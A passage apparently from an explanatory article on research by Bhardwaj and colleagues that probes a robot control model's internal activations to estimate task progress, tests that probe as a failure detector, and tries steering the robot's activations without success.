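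Like the max logit, this detector responds when something expected is missing. It probably wouldn't raise an alarm for a strange object at the edge of the table if the robot could carry on as usual, just as the toy image detector missed the plant beside the dog. It might raise one if the robot kept dropping a familiar pear. These cases are untested, because the experiments changed only the images and included no novel objects.

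The probe's estimate also stayed nearly the same when Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced "pear" with "apple" in the instruction, so it could not reveal that the robot was reaching for the wrong fruit. A second probe, trained on such swaps and applied to a deeper layer, gave estimates that did change with the instruction, but it tracked progress much less accurately.

Finally, Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to change the robot's behaviour by shifting its activations as if 20% more of the task were complete. The change did not carry over to the estimates in later layers, and the robot did not make the movements of that later stage. The directions for familiar and unfamiliar names can control whether a language model refuses, but the progress signal may not control what the robot does. The researchers tried only one direction, in one layer and at one strength, so a different intervention might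 still work.
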